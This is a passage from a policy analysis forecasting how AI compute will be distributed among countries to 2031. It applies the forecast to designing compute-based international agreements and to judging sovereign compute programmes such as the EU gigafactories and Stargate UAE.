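The forecast of 1.25-fold growth comes from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future with AI. It starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI compute in 2030. Europe 2031 projects slower growth, to about 370 gigawatts in 2031, which is more than twelve times the 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. As a check, it estimates that the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, about 700 of them, could in theory print enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute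 between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 if AI chips took half of their capacity.

Europe 2031 then divides the total between regions. For Europe, it adds up existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, which gives about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. France would have 37% of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Germany would therefore have about 0.5% of the world's compute, a tenth of the share its income predicts at an elasticity of 1.5.

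In a second scenario, Europe adopts a much more ambitious compute policy. Most of the share it gains comes from the United States, because chip factories already run near capacity and more chips for Europe mean fewer for other countries. The table compares both scenarios with today's shares and with the shares predicted from income.

| | United States | China | Europe | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
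| Hosted in 2026, in H100e | 72% | About 10% | Under 5% (EU, 2025) | At least 13% |
| Europe 2031, default for 2031, in gigawatts | Just under 70% | 15% | Just over 5% | 11% |
| Europe 2031, ambitious Europe, in gigawatts | About 60% | 13–14% | 15% | About 11% |
| Predicted from income, elasticity 1.5 | 38% | 10% | 20% (EU) | 31% |

The American share in the default scenario is less certain than it looks. Europe 2031 calculated it by subtracting the other regions' shares from the total rather than estimating it from American projects, so any error in those shares changes it too. If Chinese chips still did about half as much arithmetic per watt as the world average, China's 15% of the gigawatts would be about 7% of the compute in H100e.

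Lists of announced projects are less complete for later years. In the default scenario, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls. Part of the fall may be artificial, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and few companies announce in 2026 what they will open in 2031. The world total is projected from a trend, so it keeps growing even as the lists become less complete. The Federal Reserve staff's chart of planned clusters can instead overstate capacity in 2030, because it counts some projects with no stated opening year as opening then.

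Announced sites may never open. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Even if companies built them all, the projects would supply little more than half of the 41 gigawatts that the forecast projects for countries outside the United States, China and Europe.

The Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues can show which changes would alter where companies want to build, though it does not forecast national shares. India would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries if its projects took a year less, and the UAE would fall from first to fourth if its projects took 18 months longer. The model's ranking is therefore a poor guide to 2030 unless a forecaster also predicts each country's building times.

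Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. That is a lower bound, but it is less than a quarter of the AI Futures Project's forecast of 435 gigawatts. Published forecasts of the total thus vary much more than the American share, which Europe 2031 projects will change little by default.

### Income reasserts itself

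If income again becomes the main influence on where equipment goes, the American share will fall towards 38% and the EU's will rise towards 20%. That would probably require slower global growth, easier access to chips and faster grid connections in Europe.

The United States' share of the compute stock could not fall to 38% by the end of 2030 unless its share of purchases dropped suddenly. It would have to take only about 37% of the compute added over the next four years, down from 78% in the first half of 2026.

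The earliest sign would be a fall in the American share of new compute, which customs data would show within months. Another would be European sites opening on schedule, bringing Europe close to 8% of the world total in 2028. Large sites should also appear in rich countries with no publicly known ones, such as Italy and Australia, before they appear in poorer countries with similar building times.

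### Concentration persists

The American share could also stay near 70% or rise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects it to stay at roughly 75% because companies are building the largest new clusters in the United States. A chip shortage would help keep it there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) expected chip production to limit data centre construction for at least a year from May 2026. IFP reports that Nvidia moved production capacity from the H200, an older chip it was making for China, to Rubin chips for American customers.

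The leading AI developers are also adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, several times what Europe should have at the end of 2026. Some of that compute will be abroad, but most of the sites OpenAI has used so far are in the United States.

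Electricity is the main obstacle. Just under 70% of 370 gigawatts is about 255 gigawatts, or a fifth of the American grid's present generating capacity. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the grid added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of constant supply between 2000 and 2023. GE Vernova, a leading maker of the gas turbines that companies use to avoid waiting for the grid, has sold out through 2028. Legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new data centres.

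If concentration persists, the five American hyperscalers' share of the world's compute should stay at or above the 71% they held in late 2025, and new generations of chips should reach American sites first. The clearest warning that concentration is ending would be American companies leaving chips in storage for lack of power or moving orders to sites abroad.

### The world divides into blocs

In a divided world, a country's compute holdings would depend on whose chips it could buy. The United States and its partners would share one supply chain, and China would supply itself and perhaps others. The American government has begun Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Other states are making their own arrangements, such as a joint data-centre venture between France and the UAE worth more than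 $30 billion.

China does not yet make enough chips to equip a bloc. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate its 2025 output of AI chips at 1 to 4% of the American level. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have 15% of the world's gigawatts in 2031, which would require about 16 times its current power capacity. To get there, either China would have to make far more chips or the United States would have to relax its export controls, and relaxing them would make the world less divided.

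The first sign of a division would be large sales of Chinese AI chips abroad, which Epoch AI has not yet found. American export licences would also begin to depend more on whether the buyer's country belonged to a partnership than on who the buyer was. War could also change the distribution. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and investors may now favour safer partners than the Gulf states.

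Through 2028, continued concentration is the most likely of these outcomes, because most sites that will open by then are already under construction or have contracts for power. After that, American grid limits and slower growth in the stock of compute both favour other countries. A reasonable forecast for 2030 is 60 to 75% of H100e in the United States, 7 to 15% in China and 4 to 10% in the EU. These ranges are a judgement, and a war over Taiwan or a collapse in AI spending would make them useless.

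### AI use may spread sooner than compute

Use of AI can spread much faster than the chips it runs on. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measured use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a sample of 1 million conversations. They calculated an index for each country:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

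Israel had the highest index of AI use per head, at 7, compared with 3.6 for the United States, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Across countries, use per head was about 0.7% higher for each 1% of extra income per head. At that elasticity, a country with a tenth of American income per head would have about a fifth of American use per head. If compute had an elasticity of 1.5, the same country would have only 3% of American compute per head.

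The elasticity of 0.7 is based on the number of conversations, not the compute they used. The figures cover Claude's free and Pro plans and leave out businesses that connect their software directly to the model, which can use far more compute than someone asking a few questions. If these businesses are mostly in rich countries, the elasticity of used compute is higher than 0.7. The United States had 21.6% of Claude use and 72% of hosted compute, and its share of used compute is probably between the two.

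Anthropic's January 2026 update gave almost the same elasticity, 0.69, for 114 countries. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) split those countries into three equal groups by income and found elasticities of 0.76 in the poorest group, 0.44 in the middle and 0.63 in the richest. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Malaysia use more AI than their incomes predict and can increase their use without first growing richer.

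The lower elasticity measures how steeply use rises with income within the middle group, so it does not show whether that group lies above or below the general trend. Each group has only 38 countries. When Strauss allowed the elasticity to differ between groups, the interval for the overall figure widened from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74, which includes both 0.44 and 0.69. China is missing from the data, and India and Indonesia count as low-income, so the middle group leaves out most people in countries the World Bank defines as middle-income.

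Microsoft's researchers estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, started with anonymous data from Windows computers and multiplied three numbers:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for mobile phones

The average share of AI users worldwide was 15% by mid-2025. The UAE and Singapore led with 59%, while the United States ranked 23rd with 26%. The rank correlation between a country's share of users and its income per head was 0.83, where 1 would mean that countries had the same order on both measures. Income therefore predicts the order of countries well, but the United States has by far the most compute, and its share of users is ordinary for a rich country.

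These estimates also have weaknesses. In countries where many people refuse to share data with Microsoft, particularly in Europe, Misra and colleagues blended the local figure with the world average, which hides some of the differences between countries. The data are also sparse for China, Russia and Iran. The measure counts a person who occasionally asks a question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

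AI use can also change faster than countries can build data centres. Misra and colleagues found that AI use rose sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its free assistant in January 2025. In lower-income countries, where only 27% of people are online, lack of internet access often limits use. A government that wants more of its people to use AI by 2030 may therefore gain more from cheaper connections than from a data centre.

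## Using the forecast to design compute-based governance

The distribution of AI compute determines how many governments have to agree before a rule on it can work. In late 2026 the United States and China together host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so a rule agreed by those two governments would cover most of it. But the other 18% would fill several data centres the size of the world's largest, and the forecast suggests that it will grow about as fast as the total.

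### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most practical input to govern, because of four properties:

- **Detectable:** large-scale training takes thousands of chips, which need a big building, heavy cooling and tens of megawatts of power.
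- **Excludable:** whoever has a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that is busy for one user is not available to another.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- **Made by few firms:** TSMC, ASML and a handful of others dominate several steps of production.

Data and algorithms are harder to contain than compute, because anyone can easily copy a published paper or dataset. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

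Governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer capacity towards uses they favour, and enforce rules. For example, they could require cloud companies to report large training runs or stop serving a developer that ignores safety law. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

Their case is stronger for training models than for using them. A finished model can run on relatively few chips, and thieves can copy it, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy. They conclude that, for the most severe risks, governments must also regulate how developers build models.

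### What diffusion does to each property

The spread of chips to more countries does not make chipmaking less concentrated. A second supply chain would, and Huawei is the main candidate to build one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

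Counting chips also works fairly well as they spread to more countries, since a chip's specifications do not change when it crosses a border. However, national totals become less reliable, because the data are weakest for small holders and trading hubs such as Malaysia.

The spread of compute weakens excludability more. A developer that American cloud companies refuse to serve can turn to a provider in another jurisdiction, and each new host or owner gives it another option. Smuggling also weakens excludability, and about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

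Data centres are hardest to detect if compute spreads to smaller sites in more places. Sastry and colleagues concede that owners could hide data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that finding a site does not show what its chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. The smuggled chips in China would fill 66 sites of about 10 megawatts each.

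Sales records cover more AI compute than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that researchers can trace about 78% of the world's AI compute to the company that owns it. The rest belongs to Chinese companies as a group or to small and unknown owners. But researchers who know the owner don't always know where the compute is, and small owners leave fewer records.

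### Finding out who has to agree

A rule's designer can work out the necessary participants in four steps:

1. Choose the count that matches the rule. Inspections of buildings need hosted compute, orders to cloud companies need owned compute, and licences for AI developers need used compute.
2. Rank the states by that count and add up their shares until they reach the target.
3. Convert the share left outside into H100e and divide it by the size of cluster that the rule is meant to catch.
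4. Estimate how long the result will hold, given the growth of the world's stock and any expected change in the shares.

The third step is a short calculation:

clusters that could exist outside = (1 − share covered) × world stock ÷ size of one cluster

An agreement between the United States (72%) and China (10%) to require inspections of large data centres would cover 82% of hosted compute. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, so at least 2.7 million would fall outside the agreement. That is slightly more than the 2.5 million H100e in the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covers.

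The January figure is out of date, so the table repeats the calculation with later estimates of the stock. The last column gives a projection for a year ahead, assuming that the stock grows 2.5-fold and the two countries' combined share stays the same.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million H100e | 40 million | 100 million |
| Outside the agreement | 3.6 million H100e | 7.2 million | 18 million |
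| Clusters the size of Colossus 2 today (1.475 million) | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Clusters of 100,000 H100e | 36 | 72 | 180 |
| Clusters of 10,000 H100e | 360 | 720 | 1,800 |

These are upper limits because the compute outside the agreement is spread over many countries and owners, most of it is busy with other work, and no single actor could gather it all for one training run. Still, 82% coverage is much less reassuring than it sounds if the aim is to stop anyone from training a particular kind of model, because one large enough cluster outside the agreement could train it.

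Adding the EU would raise coverage to about 87% at most. The next countries probably have one or two percent each, and their order is too uncertain to say which government should come next. If the United States acted alone, 28% of the stock, or about 11 million H100e, would not be covered.

The United States has more AI compute than its income would predict, which makes such agreements far easier than history would suggest. If compute followed income at an elasticity of 1.5, an agreement between the United States and China would cover only 48% of the world's AI compute. Covering 81% would also require the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea, for a total of 34 governments if each EU member counts separately. The 2030 forecast puts 60 to 75% of compute in the United States and 7 to 15% in China, so an agreement between the two would still cover at least two-thirds.

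### The same exercise by owner

Ownership is the right measure for a rule that requires cloud companies to report large training runs or check who their customers are. One legislature could bind the owners of at least 74% of the world's AI compute by regulating six companies (the five American hyperscalers and SpaceXAI).

American law also covers chips on American soil, whoever owns them. Jurisdiction over American companies and over American soil would together cover 95% of the world's compute if all the other non-Chinese owners kept their chips in the United States, and 74% if the American companies owned every chip there. The true figure is somewhere in between.

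Washington would find it harder to control American-owned chips abroad than these numbers imply, because host governments may object if it decides who can use a data center on their territory.

A rule on AI developers needs a count of the compute that developers use. The US government could license all five leading developers that Epoch AI follows, since they are all American, but the licences would probably not cover most of the world's AI compute. This limited coverage is an advantage if only the largest models are dangerous, but it leaves a gap if smaller ones are too.

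### How long coverage lasts

Growth in the stock of AI compute makes any fixed rule go out of date sooner. A country with 1% of the world's AI compute had about 400,000 H100e in September 2026. If it keeps that share while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, by early 2028, about 17 months later, it will have as much compute as Colossus 2 has today.

Training is also getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance of a model as the result of two conversions:

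performance = *A*(*H*(money spent on training))

*H* converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. *A* converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. Any given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest spenders benefit from both, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older ones spread. Their lead grows if they also raise their budgets faster than everyone else, as they have done so far.

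The lead can shrink when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them. If a leader publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, others can use the model without paying to train it.

Only better algorithms matter for a compute threshold, because a cheaper chip does not change the number of operations a model needs. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that pace, a result that takes 100,000 H100e today would take 6,250 in three years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Progress in other fields may be faster or slower.

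If the compute outside an agreement grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year, the two trends multiply, and the number of outside clusters that could produce the result grows about sixfold a year.

A fixed compute threshold catches more routine training runs as budgets rise, and it misses models that once needed that much compute but can now be trained with less. Raising the threshold as frontier training runs grow keeps the rule focused on the few developers who will encounter new dangers first. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so such a threshold would need revising at least once a year.

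A moving threshold does nothing about old capabilities once they spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown advise governments to use the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to build defences, for example by having the strongest models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this will work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

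### American limits on computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing with thresholds that it had to keep changing. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, to coordinate sales to third countries. The arrangement restricted supply, as rules on AI chips could today, but it depended on both governments. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), Japan protested when the United States unilaterally raised its threshold in 1993, and chose a lower one for itself.

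From 1996 the American government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia, and Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. The government essentially banned exports to Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. Officials measured computer performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence above the levels in the table.

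| Date announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | A Stanford study judged many machines too widely available to control |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | Office computers with several new Intel chips would soon pass the old limit |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | Rapid change in the industry |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | Rapid change in the industry |
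| January 2001 | Merged into Tier 1 | 85,000 | Buyers could link cheap machines into clusters |
| January 2002 | n/a | 190,000 | A new server with 32 Intel processors reached this level |

The Tier 3 threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. From 1999 the government was committed to reviewing its policy every six months, but it was still following the market. In 1999 a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips with over 5,000 the next year, so a small business could soon have owned a computer that needed a licence for export to India.

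Clusters weakened export controls on computers more than any single product did. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that engineers had linked readily available computers to reach about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the threshold set that August. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country and so subject to stricter controls, had also built a cluster. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. It also criticised the government for basing its thresholds on what was for sale, without showing how faster computers abroad would affect American security.

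The licensing rules covered few exports. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries, and GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that only 141 of them, or 3.4%, had needed a licence. Checks after delivery were weak too. China refused them until 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections. Russia evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, then took two years to agree to move them.

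The 1990s thresholds collapsed because ordinary processors, which many firms built into computers and sold everywhere, became as fast as supercomputers. AI data-centre chips, by contrast, are not a mass-market product, and nearly all of the best ones come from one company's factories. While both conditions hold, a government can keep a threshold on AI chips below the commercial frontier for longer.

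Clusters are a bigger problem for AI because developers always train large models on many linked chips. Limiting the performance of each chip makes a powerful cluster more expensive to build but does not prevent developers from building one. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 brought back the tiers, but the government withdrew it that May.

### Proposals for an international agreement

Several groups have drafted agreements under which states would limit AI training by controlling compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and sorted their measures by three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips already hidden. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. The proposals focus less on hidden and new chips than on sites already under monitoring.

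Finding hidden chips is also the first task to fail as thresholds fall, because inspectors must look for smaller sites, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and must check more buildings. Lower thresholds don't make it harder to keep watching a monitored site or to track a chip that inspectors follow from the factory.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full 8-bit speed would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, which helps explain why the cluster limit is so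 low.

At that limit, the 18% of compute outside the United States and China could form 450,000 clusters. The draft treaty therefore can't rely on the two largest holders alone, so it also includes caps on chip production, export controls on chips and factory equipment, and limits on cloud access for countries that do not join. It assumes that a few states can control the supply of chips to everyone else, which depends on who makes chips rather than who holds them.

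*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a higher threshold and focuses on work that uses thousands of high-end chips. States would declare such work, and inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The design combines security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. It suits a world where dangerous work stays in large sites that are hard to hide, which is close to the current distribution. It would be less suited to a world with many medium-sized sites.

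The forecast suggests adding chipmaking states to an agreement before adding more compute holders. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have jurisdiction over TSMC, ASML and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. If they joined the United States and China, inspectors could follow each new chip to a monitored site. The compute outside the agreement would then stay near 7 million H100e instead of growing with the world total and reaching 18 million a year later. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking technically feasible today, but they leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes it would cause.

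### Objections

Training keeps getting cheaper, and critics argue that any control on compute will therefore fail, since the hardware needed for a given capability will eventually fit in an ordinary building. They are probably right about a ban meant to last for decades. The objection is weaker against rules that aim to catch new dangers early, because new capabilities usually appear first in the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls become less effective as hardware and algorithms improve, and recommend revising them periodically. They also warn that some narrow models could be dangerous even if trained with little compute, and no compute threshold would catch those.

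**Clusters can be split across many sites.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Satellites could not reliably detect data centres that small. If the split raised the cost by 30%, a determined state could easily afford it. Some companies may split their training anyway because no single site has enough power.

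Banking has a similar problem with customers who split a large deposit to stay under a reporting limit, and regulators respond by adding up the deposits. The equivalent for compute is to count all the chips one company owns or rents, wherever they are. This works for companies that keep honest records, but not for a state that hides its chips. Only tracking chips from the factory would keep that state from acquiring more.

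**Most states would have no say.** A two-party agreement would set rules for the whole world, though the two parties represent only about a fifth of its people. Only about 32 countries host AI chips that the public can rent, so most governments would be accepting limits on something they have never had. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same complaint, because it let five states keep their weapons. It offered the others help with civilian nuclear power, and nearly every state joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel did not.

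An agreement on compute could make a comparable offer, and Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development and use between countries among the possible uses of compute policy. They also recommend exempting small-scale compute from any controls. If controls started at 10,000 H100e, a country like Kenya, which is predicted to have about 6,000 based on its income, would face no restrictions at home. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e, a single university laboratory there could be subject to international inspection, and its government would have a much stronger claim to a seat at the negotiations.

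## Using the forecast to judge a sovereign AI programme

Governments that want a say in the rules on AI compute, or independence from them, are spending public money on their own compute. Ministers usually announce these programmes in billions of euros or thousands of chips. Neither figure is enough to judge how much a programme will change, because the world's stock of AI compute may have multiplied by the time a site opens. A forecast adds estimates of the world total on opening day and of the share that the country's income predicts.

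### A procedure

1. State what the programme is for, and choose a measure that fits that purpose.
2. Find the share of the world's AI compute that the country's income predicts, and the share it holds now.
3. Express the plan in H100e and divide it by the projected world stock on the day the site opens.
4. Find out who will own the site, who will use it and who makes its chips.
5. Compare the cost with renting the same amount of compute.

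Governments tend to list several purposes at once, and a programme can succeed at one while failing at another.

| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Security | H100e that are both on the country's soil and under local ownership |
| Local language models | H100e that developers can use for a few months at a time |
| Bargaining power | Share of the world stock, or control of a step in chipmaking |
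| Industry | Price and waiting time for local firms, compared with renting abroad |

A country's share of the world's AI compute matters mainly for bargaining power. A ministry that wants to run its own records system needs a fixed amount of compute, however much other countries have.

A country's current share of AI compute is a useful second benchmark, because income can be a poor predictor of what would happen without a programme. Based on income, the EU would be expected to host 20% of AI compute, but it hosts under 5%. A programme that added two percentage points would leave the EU far below the forecast but would still be a large improvement. A fair assessment also excludes any site that private companies would have built anyway.

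The third step is one division:

share on opening day = planned H100e ÷ (world stock now × *g*^years until opening)

Here *g* is the yearly growth factor of the world's stock, about 2.5 at present.

The Carnegie Endowment's data-centre model implies a rental price of about $21,000 a year for one H100e. Based on Colossus 2, buying one costs about $32,000, including its share of the building. Spread over four years at 6% interest, that is about $9,300 a year, and electricity adds roughly $1,000. Owning is cheaper than renting if the chips are in use more than about half the time. A small government site would cost more per chip than Colossus 2, so its break-even point would be higher, and it might struggle to find enough users.

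### The EU's gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training and running advanced models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of about €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would pay €10 billion and private investors the rest. Companies would build and run the sites, and the public money would buy time on the chips under contracts of at most five years.

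The number of chips is less clear than the budget. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), preliminary slides from the EU's joint supercomputing body, gives these minimums:

| | Sites | First phase, per site | Full size, per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Large | 3 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 7 | 220,000 | 600,000 |

The slides give the first phase in H100e but do not always give a unit for the full size. If the 600,000 are H100e, the programme costs about $57,000 each, nearly twice the cost at Colossus 2. If they are current-generation chips, worth about 2.5 H100e each, the total is 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that a site in Abu Dhabi will have 2.02 million H100e in January 2028 at a cost of $37.9 billion, or about $19,000 each. At that price, the programme's €30 billion (about $34 billion) would pay for 1.8 million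 H100e, which gives a third estimate of its size.

The other assumptions are as follows:

- The world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It then reaches about 780 million at the end of 2029.
- In a slower case, growth falls to 1.67-fold a year from 2027, and the stock reaches about 230 million.
- The EU signs contracts in the first half of 2027. The first phase opens within 18 months, as planned, and the expansion takes another 12, so the sites reach full size at the end of 2029.

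| Reading of the plan | Full size | Share of world stock, fast growth | Share, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimums are in H100e | 0.6 million H100e | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| Minimums are current chips | 1.5 million H100e | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All the money, at the Abu Dhabi cost | 1.8 million H100e | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Even under the most generous combination of assumptions, the gigafactories would hold 0.8% of the world's compute, a twenty-fifth of the share that income predicts for the EU. On the strictest reading, all seven sites at full size would have about 40% of the compute that Colossus 2 has today. The gigafactories therefore cannot close Europe's gap with the United States, and most of any improvement would have to come from private projects.

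Stan also reports that the seven sites would more than double the bloc's AI compute. That fits the larger estimates, since the bloc's share of the world's 40 million H100e in September 2026 is under 5%, or less than 2 million. The doubling is relative to today's stock, and private companies will have added a great deal more compute by the time the sites open.

Defenders of the programme can fairly answer that it has the narrower purpose of giving European researchers, start-ups and public bodies compute they could not otherwise afford. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique from a European digital policy group, reports that the EU may buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that member states must at least match it. If together they got a third of the capacity, public users would have at least 200,000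 H100e, about 45 times as much as Leonardo, Italy's public research supercomputer.

At the Carnegie rental price, the €10 billion of public money could instead rent about 110,000 H100e for five years. Public buyers may get more compute than that from the gigafactories, because EuroHPC JU will score bids partly on the price per chip-hour. The scheme is also a rental contract, but with conditions on where the chips are and who runs them. Europe's gain over ordinary renting therefore depends on those conditions.

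The lead company in each consortium must be established in the EU and under European control, and data must stay in the EU. In the Oxford typology, the sites would count as European by territory and provider. The chips would mostly be American, and CDE Almería reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. According to the EuroHPC slides, operators that buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on how the chips are used.

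Open Future objects mainly to the customers the tender allows. A gigafactory needs large buyers from the start, and these can include American hyperscalers, which may run their own services outside the sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they will move towards more European customers over time. A site could otherwise meet every formal condition and sell most of its capacity to the companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

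Much of the money isn't certain either. The EU has committed €1 billion, and the other €4 billion of its contribution depends on its post-2027 long-term budget, which member states have not agreed. In October the Commission extended the deadline for bids after receiving none. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. Bids for medium sites are due by 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budget procedures. Several groups are preparing bids, including a Nordic-Baltic consortium with Nokia and Telia and a Spanish one with Telefónica and Santander.

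### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

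Deliveries have been slower than the announcements. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). G42's limit equals about 88,000 H100e, roughly a third of what the first 200 megawatts of the site can hold. According to Wccftech, the UAE says a first batch has arrived but does not say how many chips it contained. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed no compute in operation and expected 253,000 H100e in December. The December date is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old.

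Income predicts that the UAE will hold about 0.5% of the world's compute, at any elasticity between 1 and 2. The programme's first 200 megawatts would match that, at about 0.5% of the 50 million H100e expected worldwide at the end of 2026. The full gigawatt would be about 1.6% of the world's compute in January 2028, or three times the prediction. The programme would therefore take the UAE well above the share its income predicts if the gigawatt arrives on time. If the same chips came 18 months late, they would be 0.4%.

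The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has made a delay more likely. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say that the UAE now plans to spread the rest of the campus over several sites. Officials are considering air defences, and some of the buildings may go underground or inside mountains. G42 says that work is progressing as planned, and an Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region "have not changed". Reuters could not establish how much the new design would cost, but the cost per chip will probably rise because dispersal gives up some of the savings of a single large site.

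The war also improved the UAE's access to chips. In July 2026 the United States allowed the UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to buy AI chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's part in the campaign against Iran, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Earlier agreements had reportedly limited purchases to 100,000 advanced chips a year, too few to fill the gigawatt by 2028 with current chips.

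The site would give the UAE compute that it hosts and owns, but OpenAI is the expected user. The ownership may change too, since G42 plans to become an American company. If it does, the UAE's largest AI site would have an American owner, user and chip vendor, and only its territory would be Emirati. The UAE would still earn rent from the site and could inspect or tax it, but such a programme is better described as an export industry than as a source of independence.

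### India

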